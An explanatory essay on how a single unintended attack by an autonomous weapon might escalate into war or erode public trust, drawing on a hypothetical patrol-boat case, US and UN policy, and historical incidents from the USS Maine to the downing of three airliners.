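# The "one event" scenario: how a single autonomous weapons incident could cause rapid escalation and loss of public trust

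## What the scenario claims, step by step

The "one event" scenario concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In the scenario, a weapon makes an attack that nobody intended, and the other side mistakes it for a deliberate act and responds militarily before anyone has established the error. The conflict then keeps escalating in intensity or scope because leaders cannot or will not halt it. The same incident could also turn publics and governments against the weapon or the people who use it.

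### A patrol boat fires

In a hypothetical case, states A and B dispute a strait. During a tense week, A sends twelve uncrewed patrol boats to hold a line across it and switches them to a mode in which they can fire without human approval. One night, a boat launches a missile at a frigate from B and kills nine sailors. Nobody in A ordered the shot. A's duty officers learn of it from an alert, and at first they know no more about the cause than B's defence minister does. A's engineers will need three days to discover that the boat's software misclassified the frigate's new radar as the start of an attack.

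The boat is an autonomous weapon under US policy, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The core of that wording dates from 2012, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

There is no binding international definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, but a group of government experts adopted a characterization in September 2026 at UN talks on conventional weapons. As Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it requires that weapons and other components together be able to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results and without intervention by the operator. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation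 despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the September talks told delegates that the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. A boat may be able to fire both by itself and on command, and the frigate's captain cannot tell from its hull which has just happened.

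How much a person could have done about the shot depends on the arrangement between operator and machine. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes three:

- **Human in the loop.** The boat finds a target, stops and waits. An officer must approve each attack.
- **Human on the loop.** The boat attacks unless an officer steps in. The officer can stop attacks under way.
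- **Human out of the loop.** The officer can neither approve an attack nor stop it in time, perhaps because jamming has cut the link.

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 policy, according to the note introducing Scharre (2023). Under the current version of that policy, a weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. The three terms are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India pointed out in October 2026, and the real degree of control depends on whether the operator can act before the weapon does. Scharre compares weak supervision to a steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed, which gives an inattentive passenger only an illusion of control.

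Scharre's 2016 statement that autonomous weapons generally did not exist is out of date. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, describes a future move from a human in the loop to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human always remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

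### From one shot to a war

The path from the patrol boat to a wider conflict has four steps.

1. An autonomous weapon makes an unintended engagement.
2. The other side takes the attack for a deliberate one.
3. The other side replies before anyone has established the error.
4. Leaders cannot stop the exchange, or will not.

An unintended engagement is an attack that the people responsible for a weapon did not intend it to make. One stated purpose of the current US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to limit the failures that lead to such attacks. Bugs, hacking and enemy deception can all cause one, but it can also happen when the weapon works correctly. Scharre describes an armed autonomous drone that, while patrolling during a crisis, correctly recognises an enemy target and attacks it when its commanders wanted no attack. He argues that launching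 a single-use weapon is already a decision to use force, whereas sending such a drone on patrol before hostilities may leave the machine to decide whether to start them.

Such a shot leads to accidental escalation, a term that *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) uses for escalation from events that nobody intended. The paper distinguishes this from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not foresee how provocative the other side will find the act. If B had attacked merely because A switched its boats to automatic, the escalation would have been inadvertent. A single conflict can involve both kinds. Suppose B responds to the missile by bombing the boats' home port, which B considers a measured reply but A considers the start of a war. The conflict began by accident, and B then escalated it inadvertently by misjudging how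 A would see the bombing.

B would think the missile was deliberate partly because it knows little about the boats. Sacks describes a naval blockade much like A's, in which uncrewed vessels attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. In his account, the blockade is most stable when the vessels behave as predictably as their owners expect and the approaching side has understood the warning. If the vessels are unpredictable and the warning has not got through, neither side knows what will happen if a craft crosses the line. He adds that secrecy makes it hard for a rival to tell defensive systems from offensive ones, and that engineers often cannot trace why a neural network produced a given decision.

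B's officers may well suspect an error from the start, which is a fair objection to this step. They know that software fails, and a state planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to begin with one missile from one boat. But A would also claim a software error after deliberately probing B's defences, so B can't conclude much from that claim until evidence supports it.

In the third step, B may respond before investigators establish what happened. A's engineers need three days to find the evidence. The search could take longer if the boats work as a network because, as Sari observes, one sensor may supply the data and another component may process it before a weapon fires, and the combination may change with the circumstances. Whether B waits depends largely on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or in haste. A government that expects to lose its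 fleet by morning has a strong reason to act tonight, while one that has lost nine sailors but still has a secure navy can wait, however angry it is. The step therefore looks plausible in some crises and rather weak in others, and the weapon's autonomy only partly explains the difference.

The fourth step has two versions. In the first, leaders cannot stop the exchange because automated systems on each side respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Writers on the subject call this a flash war. In the second, leaders choose not to stop it because backing down would do too much damage. Sacks cites the political scientist James Fearon's idea of "tying hands", in which a government stakes its credibility on responding to aggression. Such a commitment may deter an attack, but it also means that restraint after an accidental attack would damage the government's credibility, whether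 or not automated systems are involved.

### Loss of trust without a war

Suppose instead that A telephones B within the hour, admits that its boat fired in error and withdraws the other eleven. B accepts this, and the fighting never starts. A may still face a political crisis at home and among its allies. This half of the argument depends only on the first step, so its conditions are probably easier to meet.

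"Public trust" covers support for autonomous boats, confidence in the armed forces that sent them out, and belief in the government's account of what happened. One can fall while another holds. A prompt admission might preserve belief in the government while support for the boats collapses. If A blames B's frigate and the recovered wreckage contradicts that account, people may stop believing the government but still support the weapon.

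The claims about escalation and loss of public trust are connected in one way. A government that has lied about an earlier incident will find it harder to persuade a rival that the next one was a mistake, and a rival that does not believe the explanation is more likely to retaliate.

### What autonomy changes about a failure

Crewed ships also fire on the wrong targets, but Scharre singles out autonomous weapons because of what he calls damage potential, the harm that a failing system can do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on the hazard of the task (what the weapon carries, what it attacks and where) and on the time between the failure and the correction. For weapons, he also includes the speed of the attacks, the supply of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel.

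He illustrates this with anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting software. That software could mistake friendly radars for enemy ones.

- The HARM, a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area. Once the crew notices the error, they fire no more.
- The Harpy, a munition that circles in search of radars and dives into one, can stay up for more than two and a half hours over a wide area. It is likelier to come across a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one.
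- A hypothetical drone with a human in the loop would also search widely. It would ask for approval before each shot, which gives its controller the chance to notice the pattern and stop.
- A hypothetical drone with no such check could stay aloft for 8 to 24 hours and go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the UN expert group circulated in December 2025, proposed limits on much the same quantities: how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it makes. It also proposed a means of deactivating the weapon in time. The September 2026 text has replaced that draft.

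Scharre also points out that identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. He mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Human crews make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

This argument is about how bad a failure becomes, and it leaves open how often failures happen. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, and that a person in the loop will not prevent every failure, only limit what follows. For escalation, ammunition and endurance hardly matter if one missile is enough to start a war. The shared flaw matters much more because it affects what B is likely to believe. One boat firing on one frigate might be an accident, but if five boats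 fire on five ships within the hour, B will see a coordinated attack and A will struggle to persuade it otherwise.

### How likely is the whole chain?

An argument with several steps can sound more probable than it is. Take some invented numbers. Once an unintended engagement has occurred, let there be a probability of 0.2 that the other side thinks it deliberate; if so, 0.2 that it replies too early; and if it does, 0.2 that leaders fail to stop the exchange. The chance that the incident escalates is then

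0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

More than 99 incidents in 100 would pass without a war. But the number of incidents matters as well. If 100 of them occur, and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one escalation is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

A sceptic can cite the first figure and a worried admiral the second, and they need not disagree about anything.

The doubtful assumption is independence, because a crisis raises all three probabilities together. Suppose half the incidents happen in calm periods, when each step has a probability of 0.05, and half in crises, when each has a probability of 0.35. The average for each step is still 0.2, but the chance that an incident escalates rises to a little over 2%, and the chance that at least one of 100 incidents does so rises to about 89%.

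Dependence between incidents can also lower the chance of at least one escalation. If all 100 incidents involve the same two governments, for example, there might be a 10% chance that their relations are so poor that 8% of incidents escalate, and a 90% chance that none do. The average escalation rate would again be 0.8%, but the chance of at least one escalation would be only about 10%. A first incident might also lead governments to repair the software or install a hotline, or it might leave a grudge that makes the second more dangerous. And a flaw shared by twelve boats could cause twelve wrong shots in one night, which would not be twelve independent trials.

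No one knows how many incidents to expect, either. Scharre draws on the theory of normal accidents, which are failures caused by unforeseen interactions in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly. He warns that people often cannot predict the rate of such failures in advance. The result of the arithmetic depends strongly on its inputs, and the only evidence for those inputs comes from individual cases. Few of these cases involve an autonomous weapon, and most test only one or two steps of the argument.

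| Part of the argument | Cases that test it |
|---|---|
| An automated system makes an error, and people do or do not catch it | Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003; two machine errors that people caught, in 1983 and 2026 |
| The other side thinks the act deliberate and replies too early | The USS *Maine* in 1898 and the Dogger Bank shooting in 1904; three airliners that armed forces shot down by mistake, in 1983, 1988 and 2020; two stray missiles in 2022 |
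| Leaders cannot or will not stop the exchange | The stock market crash of 2010, for speed; war games and the loss of drones, for willingness to retaliate |
| Public trust falls, with or without escalation | Accidents that changed how governments treated a weapon; survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a story; civilian deaths in Minab and Zaporizhzhia in 2026 |

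## The USS Maine in 1898 and the Dogger Bank shooting in 1904

The sinking of the Maine and the Dogger Bank shooting each left a government to decide, with people dead and the public angry, whether it had suffered an accident or an attack. The "one event" scenario involves the same decision, although neither incident involved an automated weapon. The United States went to war with Spain after the Maine sank. Britain prepared to fight Russia over the Dogger Bank shooting, then agreed to an inquiry.

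### An explosion in Havana

In January 1898 Cuba was in revolt against Spain, its colonial ruler. According to the encyclopedia entry *Maine, Sinking of the USS*, the American consul in Havana asked for a warship to protect American lives and property, and the Spanish authorities reluctantly let the battleship *Maine* into the harbour. At 9.40 p.m. on 15 February the forward part of the ship blew up. The explosion killed 252 men, and another 14 later died of their injuries, according to RealClearHistory (2019).

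Many naval officers at first thought a fire in one of the Maine's coal bunkers had set off the ammunition next to it, as political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (1978) notes in *Accidentes y crisis*. An influential part of the American press wanted war and told readers that Spain had sabotaged the ship.

The US Navy convened a court of inquiry, which heard from divers and other witnesses and gave its findings on 21 March. The findings, reproduced in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Report of the Naval Court of Inquiry*, relied heavily on the shape of the wreck. Part of the outer hull was about 34 feet above its normal position, and the bottom plates were bent into an upside-down V. The court concluded that only a mine under the ship could have done this, and that the mine had then set off at least two of the ship's magazines. It found no evidence that would let it hold anyone responsible.

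Spain's investigators concluded that nothing outside the ship had caused the explosion. The US Navy's court took care not to blame the Spanish government, but after it reported, the American demand for action became overwhelming, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay*. President William McKinley asked Congress on 11 April for authority to use force in Cuba, and Congress declared war on 25 April, 69 days after the explosion.

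In 1911 army engineers exposed the wreck, and a second board of inquiry found hull plates bent inward and again blamed a mine. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*, technical experts at the time disagreed with both findings and thought that coal had caught fire by itself. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had created the American nuclear navy, reached the same conclusion in a 1976 book. In his account, heat from the burning coal passed through a quarter-inch bulkhead and exploded the shells on the other side. A 1998 study for the National Geographic Society found signs of a mine but no conclusive evidence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remember the Maine*. Historians writing for the U.S. Navy consider a mine effectively impossible given the state of the ship. An internal fire is the likelier cause, but nobody has proved it.

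### Did the Maine cause the war?

The popular account of 1898 is close to the "one event" scenario. In *A Day to Remember the Maine*, the Los Angeles Times wrote that an accident people mistook for an attack started the United States on its path to world power.

Historians have become less willing to give one explosion that much weight. The encyclopedia entry *Maine, U.S.S., Sinking of the* describes the United States and Spain as already heading for conflict over Cuba, with neither willing to back down. Louis Pérez notes in *The War of 1898* that American governments had long seen control of the island as a matter of national security. Rickover suggested that the judges in the inquiry knew war was coming and were guided more by this than by the technical evidence. In a passage from his book on History Matters, he doubts that a court would have blamed a mine if a ship had suffered the same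 damage in a friendly port.

If Rickover is right, the misreading was partly a product of the crisis, so the *Maine* is a poor example of an accident that turned peace into war. The explosion may still have affected when the war began. Lebow argues that McKinley used the public's anger to convince Spain that he would intervene in Cuba unless the two governments reached a settlement soon, but that Spain could not concede enough to satisfy American opinion, which left McKinley little choice but to fight. On this account, the explosion left less time for a settlement in the spring of 1898 and made a modest one harder for an American president to accept. That claim is defensible, but it is much harder to argue that there would have been no war without the explosion.

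The Maine case also suggests that waiting for an investigation is not always enough to avoid disaster. The American government waited five weeks for its investigators, who probably got the cause of the explosion wrong.

### A fleet fires on trawlers

In October 1904 Russia was losing a war with Japan. It sent its Baltic fleet, under Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, on a voyage of more than 10,000 miles to relieve the Russian base at Port Arthur. Russian intelligence had warned Rozhestvensky that Japanese torpedo boats, disguised as fishing vessels, might ambush him in or near the North Sea. Lebow traces the warnings to a Russian officer's spy network in Copenhagen, whose agents were anxious to justify their cost.

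An international commission later reconstructed the events in a report that appears in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905). On the evening of 21 October, the transport *Kamchatka*, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, met a Swedish ship and other vessels and opened fire on them. At 8.45 its captain signalled that torpedo boats were attacking him from all sides. Rozhestvensky calculated that these boats could catch up with him at about one in the morning, and at ten he told his ships to watch more closely.

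At about one o'clock, officers on the flagship saw a green rocket. The leader of a fishing fleet from Hull had fired it to tell his trawlers which way to fish. Lookouts then saw a vessel roughly two nautical miles away that seemed to be approaching without lights. Under a searchlight, they took it for a torpedo boat, and the admiral gave the order to fire.

The Russians kept firing for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five others. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the *Aurora*, which the commissioners suspected might have been the vessel that drew the first shots.

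Another part of the Russian fleet had met the same trawlers a little earlier. Its admiral put a searchlight on the nearest one, saw that it was harmless and sailed on. A crew that looked first could therefore recognise the trawlers. Rozhestvensky recognised one after the shooting began and signalled his ships not to fire on trawlers, but he could not stop them quickly. He normally marked targets with his searchlight, but every ship was sweeping the sea with its own lights, so the gunners could easily mistake which targets he meant.

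The Dogger Bank shooting complicates Scharre's argument that large numbers of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Crews on several ships made the same mistake because they had received the same false warnings and were following the same flagship. Shared fear can evidently produce a common error, as shared software can.

### Britain prepares for war

Rozhestvensky sailed on without helping the trawlers or telling any nearby government that they needed help. When the news reached London on Monday 24 October, crowds jeered the Russian ambassador and filled Trafalgar Square. Prime Minister Arthur Balfour expected an election soon, and most of his cabinet was already hostile to Russia.

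On 26 October the cabinet approved an ultimatum requiring the Russian fleet to stop at Vigo, in Spain, and put ashore the officers responsible and the witnesses. Russia also had to promise a full and impartial inquiry. Balfour was due to speak in Southampton two days later and would either announce that Russia had accepted or use words that he thought amounted in practice to a declaration of war. He put the chance of war at 50%, according to Lebow, who counts 28 battleships and 44 cruisers around Gibraltar by that evening. The next day the Admiralty told the admiral there that he might have to stop the Russians, by persuasion if possible and by force if necessary.

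Britain and Russia came close to war over what Britain saw as recklessness rather than a planned attack. Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, was not convinced that the shooting was a simple accident, but he put it down to a Russian habit of shooting first and asking questions afterwards. He expected more such incidents unless Russia accepted the usual rules at sea, on which British trade depended. The usual version of the "one event" scenario overlooks that the injured side can believe nobody ordered the attack and still find an apology insufficient.

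### The commission of inquiry

Russia's foreign minister called the British demands humiliating and said that no great power could accept them. Rozhestvensky made things worse by claiming in his report that two torpedo boats had attacked him and that the trawlers had apparently been helping them.

France was allied with Russia and had recently settled its own disputes with Britain. According to Lebow, the French ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, suggested handing the investigation to an international body. Russia could accept that more easily than an inquiry judged by British officers, partly because the tsar had promoted international arbitration at the 1899 Hague peace conference. The tsar's agreement arrived on 28 October, and Balfour cut the warlike passages from his speech.

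The two governments signed a declaration setting out the terms in St Petersburg on 25 November (FCDO, 1904). They used a procedure from the 1899 Hague convention, under which a commission of inquiry establishes the facts and each government decides how to respond. Arbitration would have bound them to accept the result. Britain wanted the commission to determine the degree of blame, but Russia objected to the word "blame". Russia gave way after the text was widened to cover people from other countries and no longer seemed aimed only at Russian officers.

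Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, Austria-Hungary and the United States, began hearing evidence in Paris in January 1905 and reported in late February. The majority found that there had been no torpedo boats, that the firing was not justifiable and that Rozhestvensky was responsible for it. They also thought the ships had fired to starboard for longer than necessary. The Russian member disagreed and maintained that suspicious vessels had provoked the shooting.

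But the report also favoured Russia in several ways. The majority considered Rozhestvensky's standing orders reasonable in wartime, even though they let the officer of the watch open fire on his own initiative if an obvious attack came from ahead. All five admirals accepted that he had tried to spare any trawlers he recognised, and declared that nothing in their findings should discredit his military qualities or his humanity. *The Dogger Bank Verdict* (1905), in New Zealand's Cromwell Argus, called the report a fair attempt to "split the difference". Russia had defended the shooting but offered to compensate the victims, and in March it paid £65,000.

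### Why only one led to war

By April 1898 the United States was demanding changes in Cuba that Spain would not make, and the loss of the *Maine* added to a dispute that an apology could not have settled. By 1904, in contrast, Lansdowne had been hoping for years to reach an understanding with Russia, and Russia, already losing to Japan, had little reason to want a second enemy.

The two crises also differed in the pressure to act quickly. Lansdowne and Balfour suspected that the Russians were stalling until their fleet was beyond the Royal Navy's reach. This gave Britain a reason to act at once, and such pressure makes a crisis unstable. The pressure eased when Russia agreed that the ships involved would stay at Vigo, and Britain could then wait four months for a report. The Americans had no comparable reason to hurry in 1898, yet the five weeks of their inquiry did little to calm anyone.

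In 1898 the United States and Spain investigated separately, and each reached the answer that suited it. The Paris commission on the Dogger Bank shooting included neutral members, and Britain and Russia could both accept its report, although they never agreed about the torpedo boats. The immediate danger had passed in October, before the five admirals met, so the report itself did not prevent a war. It helped most that the two governments could agree to an inquiry without either first admitting fault.

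Governments have seldom used the method since. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports in all, the last from 1962. Modern agreements on military incidents mostly rely on quicker contact between the two sides.

Lebow's wider conclusion counts against the scenario. He argues that genuine accidents very rarely cause serious crises, and in the twentieth century up to 1978 he found only one, the Dogger Bank shooting, that took two countries to the edge of war. How dangerous an accident is depends less on the number of deaths than on relations between the countries and the interest it threatens. Governments can also call a deliberate attack an accident. When Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* in 1937, leaders in both countries suspected that Japanese officers had done it on purpose to start a confrontation, but neither government wanted a war, so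 they treated it as a mistake.

He also thinks a crisis is more likely if the injured side expects the accident to happen again, which is why Britain demanded punishment and guarantees in 1904. This factor is less reassuring for autonomous weapons. In the patrol boat case, B would know that eleven more boats were running the same software and would have good grounds for refusing to accept regrets alone.

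### Do wars start by accident?

Some scholars doubt that any war has ever started by accident. The best known is the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth in *The Causes of War* (1973). He concluded that "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'" (quoted in Lehmann, *The Paradoxes of War*). In his view, leaders decide to fight because they expect to gain by it, although they do not intend a long war or defeat.

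The usual counterexample is the First World War. Quackenbush (2023) argues in *The problem with accidental war* that modern research has ruled it out, because the war began with deliberate choices. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on 1914 also supports the view that the war was deliberate. According to an H-Diplo summary, he finds that German, Russian and French leaders were all thinking in terms of preventive war, meaning fighting now because conditions will be worse later.

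In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply Blainey's view to China and the United States. They argue that a military accident can supply a pretext for war but cannot cause one. They cite the mistaken American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane in 2001. Both killed people and caused serious tension, but neither created a real prospect of war. They add that too much fear of accidents can make a government timid, which a rival may exploit.

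Much of this is compatible with the scenario. Quackenbush defines an accidental war as one that breaks out without anyone deciding to fight. In the patrol boat case, B's leaders decide to strike, even if they are wrong about the missile. The resulting war would be deliberate, but it would not have happened that week without a software error. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that wars leaders never authorised are rare and that leaders often hold back, but that incidents can still make a crisis worse.

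The better reply is that Blainey studied wars that happened, which leaves out the Dogger Bank crisis. If the tsar's answer had come too late and the two fleets had fought, the war would have looked deliberate and passed Blainey's test, because a cabinet decision, an ultimatum and decades of rivalry would have preceded it. Yet any full explanation would have had to include a mistaken order given at one in the morning. A sceptic can answer that Britain and Russia avoided war because neither wanted one, as Blainey's theory predicts. That is probably most of the explanation, though Balfour, who knew what both governments wanted, still thought the odds of war were even.

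The wars Blainey studied also began with orders that people gave. They are good evidence about leaders who must choose whether to retaliate, but much weaker evidence about a flash war, in which leaders might never get that choice.

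## Three airliners shot down by mistake: 1983, 1988 and 2020

Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, an American warship shot down an Iranian one in 1988, and an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. The three attacks killed 735 people. In each case somebody chose to fire and was wrong about the target, so these were not unintended engagements. But both kinds of mistake leave other governments with much the same problem, because they have only the attacker's word that nobody meant to kill civilians.

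### Korean Air Lines 007

Korean Air Lines Flight 007 left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 with 269 people on board. Soon after take-off the crew turned to a heading of 245 degrees on air traffic control's instructions, and the aircraft held it for about five hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*. The autopilot was in "heading" mode, which follows a compass bearing. The crew should have switched it to a mode that follows a programmed route.

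They may have forgotten to turn the switch, or turned it too late. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the navigation mode on that model took over only when the plane was within 7.5 miles of its planned route. Farther away, the autopilot held the old heading until the plane came within that distance or somebody noticed.

The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, examined the flight recorders in 1993. It found no major navigation fault and no evidence that the crew knew they were off course or had seen the fighters following them. ICAO noted that other crews had also taken too long to discover such navigation errors. *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993) reports that the airliner was 360 miles off course by the end and close to a military base on the Soviet island of Sakhalin.

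Soviet fighters tried to intercept the airliner over the Kamchatka Peninsula and reached it near Sakhalin. ICAO found that staff in the Soviet command centres assumed it was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. When the airliner climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, a routine change that controllers in Tokyo had approved, the Soviet staff thought it was trying to escape. Nobody called the crew on the emergency frequency or any other. Ground control told the fighter pilot, Gennadiy Osipovich, to flash his lights and fire his cannon to attract attention, but ICAO could not establish how far he was from the airliner when he did so. He then shot it down on orders from the ground.

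Soviet radar had been following the aircraft for more than two hours by then. The Soviets were short of time only at the end, when it was about to leave their airspace, and they could have radioed it much earlier. They kept their first assumption because nobody seriously tried to test it.

The Soviet government at first announced only that an unidentified aircraft had entered Soviet airspace and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It admitted the shootdown on 6 September, the day American diplomats played the pilot's intercepted radio messages at the UN Security Council, but still claimed that the airliner had been spying. Soviet searchers found the flight recorders that autumn, and the government kept them secret. Russian president Boris Yeltsin handed them to ICAO in January 1993, according to the South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story*.

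President Ronald Reagan called the shootdown a massacre and a crime against humanity, and several Western countries suspended air links with the Soviet Union for some weeks. Reagan did not respond with force, and arms talks in Geneva continued until November, when they broke down over American missiles in Europe. Relations were already poor, so it is hard to say how much of the later hostility the shootdown caused. But it made each government more willing to believe the worst of the other. Less than four weeks after the shootdown, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack.

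### Iran Air 655

In 1988 American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's shipping. On 3 July the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missile launchers. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the event almost second by second.

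The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault over the 4 July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The *Vincennes* was shooting at the boats, and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The whole flight lasted about seven minutes (times are in UTC):

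- **06:47.** The ship's radar picks up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as local orders require for all aircraft coming from Iran.
- **06:50.** Another operator sees a transponder code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14s, and the report spreads through the control room. One of the ship's guns jams.
- **06:51.** The *Vincennes* tells its commanders that it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away. They agree but tell it to warn the aircraft first. An officer jumps up and says it may be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raises a hand to acknowledge him.
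- **06:52.** The aircraft passes the 20-mile mark. Rogers holds his fire because the ship has detected no radar signals that would suggest a fighter.
- **06:53.** Towards the end of this minute, an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is losing height.
- **06:54.** Rogers turns the firing key at five seconds past the minute. The first missile hits 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet.

Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, and it never descended before the missile hit. One operator reported a descent, although his console would have shown the climb. He repeated the report whenever the internal circuit was free, and was eventually shouting. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console. He later said that he had worked with these people and had no reason to doubt them.

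The F-14 code was also wrong. According to the investigation, the operator aimed his identification equipment at the airliner as it took off and then left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on, but the equipment still covered the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code. Aegis logged only a civilian code from the airliner.

Investigators and later writers disagree about why the crew reported a descent. Medical experts who advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress rejects information that does not fit what he expects. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range, which was falling, with altitude.

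The other main explanation is that the ship's computer caused confusion by changing track numbers. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Aegis changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, to match the number a nearby American ship was using, and that 4474 then passed to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received a correct report about the jet, which was descending at 450 knots, instead of one about the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up involving 4131, but this account involves 4474. His timeline lists an operator briefly calling up 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. That gives the account some support, though several men remembered a descent and one computer error may not explain all their memories.

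Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The ship broadcast repeated radio warnings, but they did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides* judged from his own radar that the aircraft was a civilian flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

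The Pentagon announced the same day that the ship had mistaken an airliner for a fighter, and Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, expressed deep regret, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in *US blames Iran for downing of IR 655* (2017). Much of the detail in Crowe's first account was wrong, however. He said the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. While the inquiry was still under way, Vice President George Bush insisted that the United States was not at fault, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*.

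The Pentagon published the findings in August. It admitted the errors, planned changes to the Aegis displays and disciplined no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

Iran's government maintains that the United States shot the aircraft down recklessly and broke international law, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*. Reagan sent a note of deep regret but no formal apology. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead but did not admit liability.

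### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad. Five days later, at about two in the morning, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops were using. Iran expected the United States to hit back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile launchers to positions around Tehran, but it left the airspace over the city open to airliners.

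One of those launchers shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off at 06:12, killing all 176 people on board. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the event from Iran's official reports, public videos and classified intelligence. According to Iran, the crew had set up the launcher with its direction indicator 105 degrees off. An airliner climbing away from the airport, which was south-east of the launcher, would therefore have appeared to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

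At 06:13:56 the operator classed the aircraft as a threat. At 06:14:19 he tried to describe it to a coordination centre, whose approval he needed before firing, but the message did not get through. After 20 seconds without an answer, he launched a missile. He launched another 30 seconds later.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the general in charge of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's own timeline, 43 seconds passed between his classifying the target and firing. Hajizadeh also said that the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and told every unit to be vigilant. The United States had launched none, so if Hajizadeh is right, false warnings had led the crew to expect one.

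Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the message. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. It also objected to putting the blame on one man. Four other airliners had taken off after the launcher was moved, by Iran's account, and each should have appeared in the wrong place on the radar. Iran had claimed that the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, but the Canadians thought this unlikely on a night of high alert. If they are right, the operator's superiors had several chances to notice the fault.

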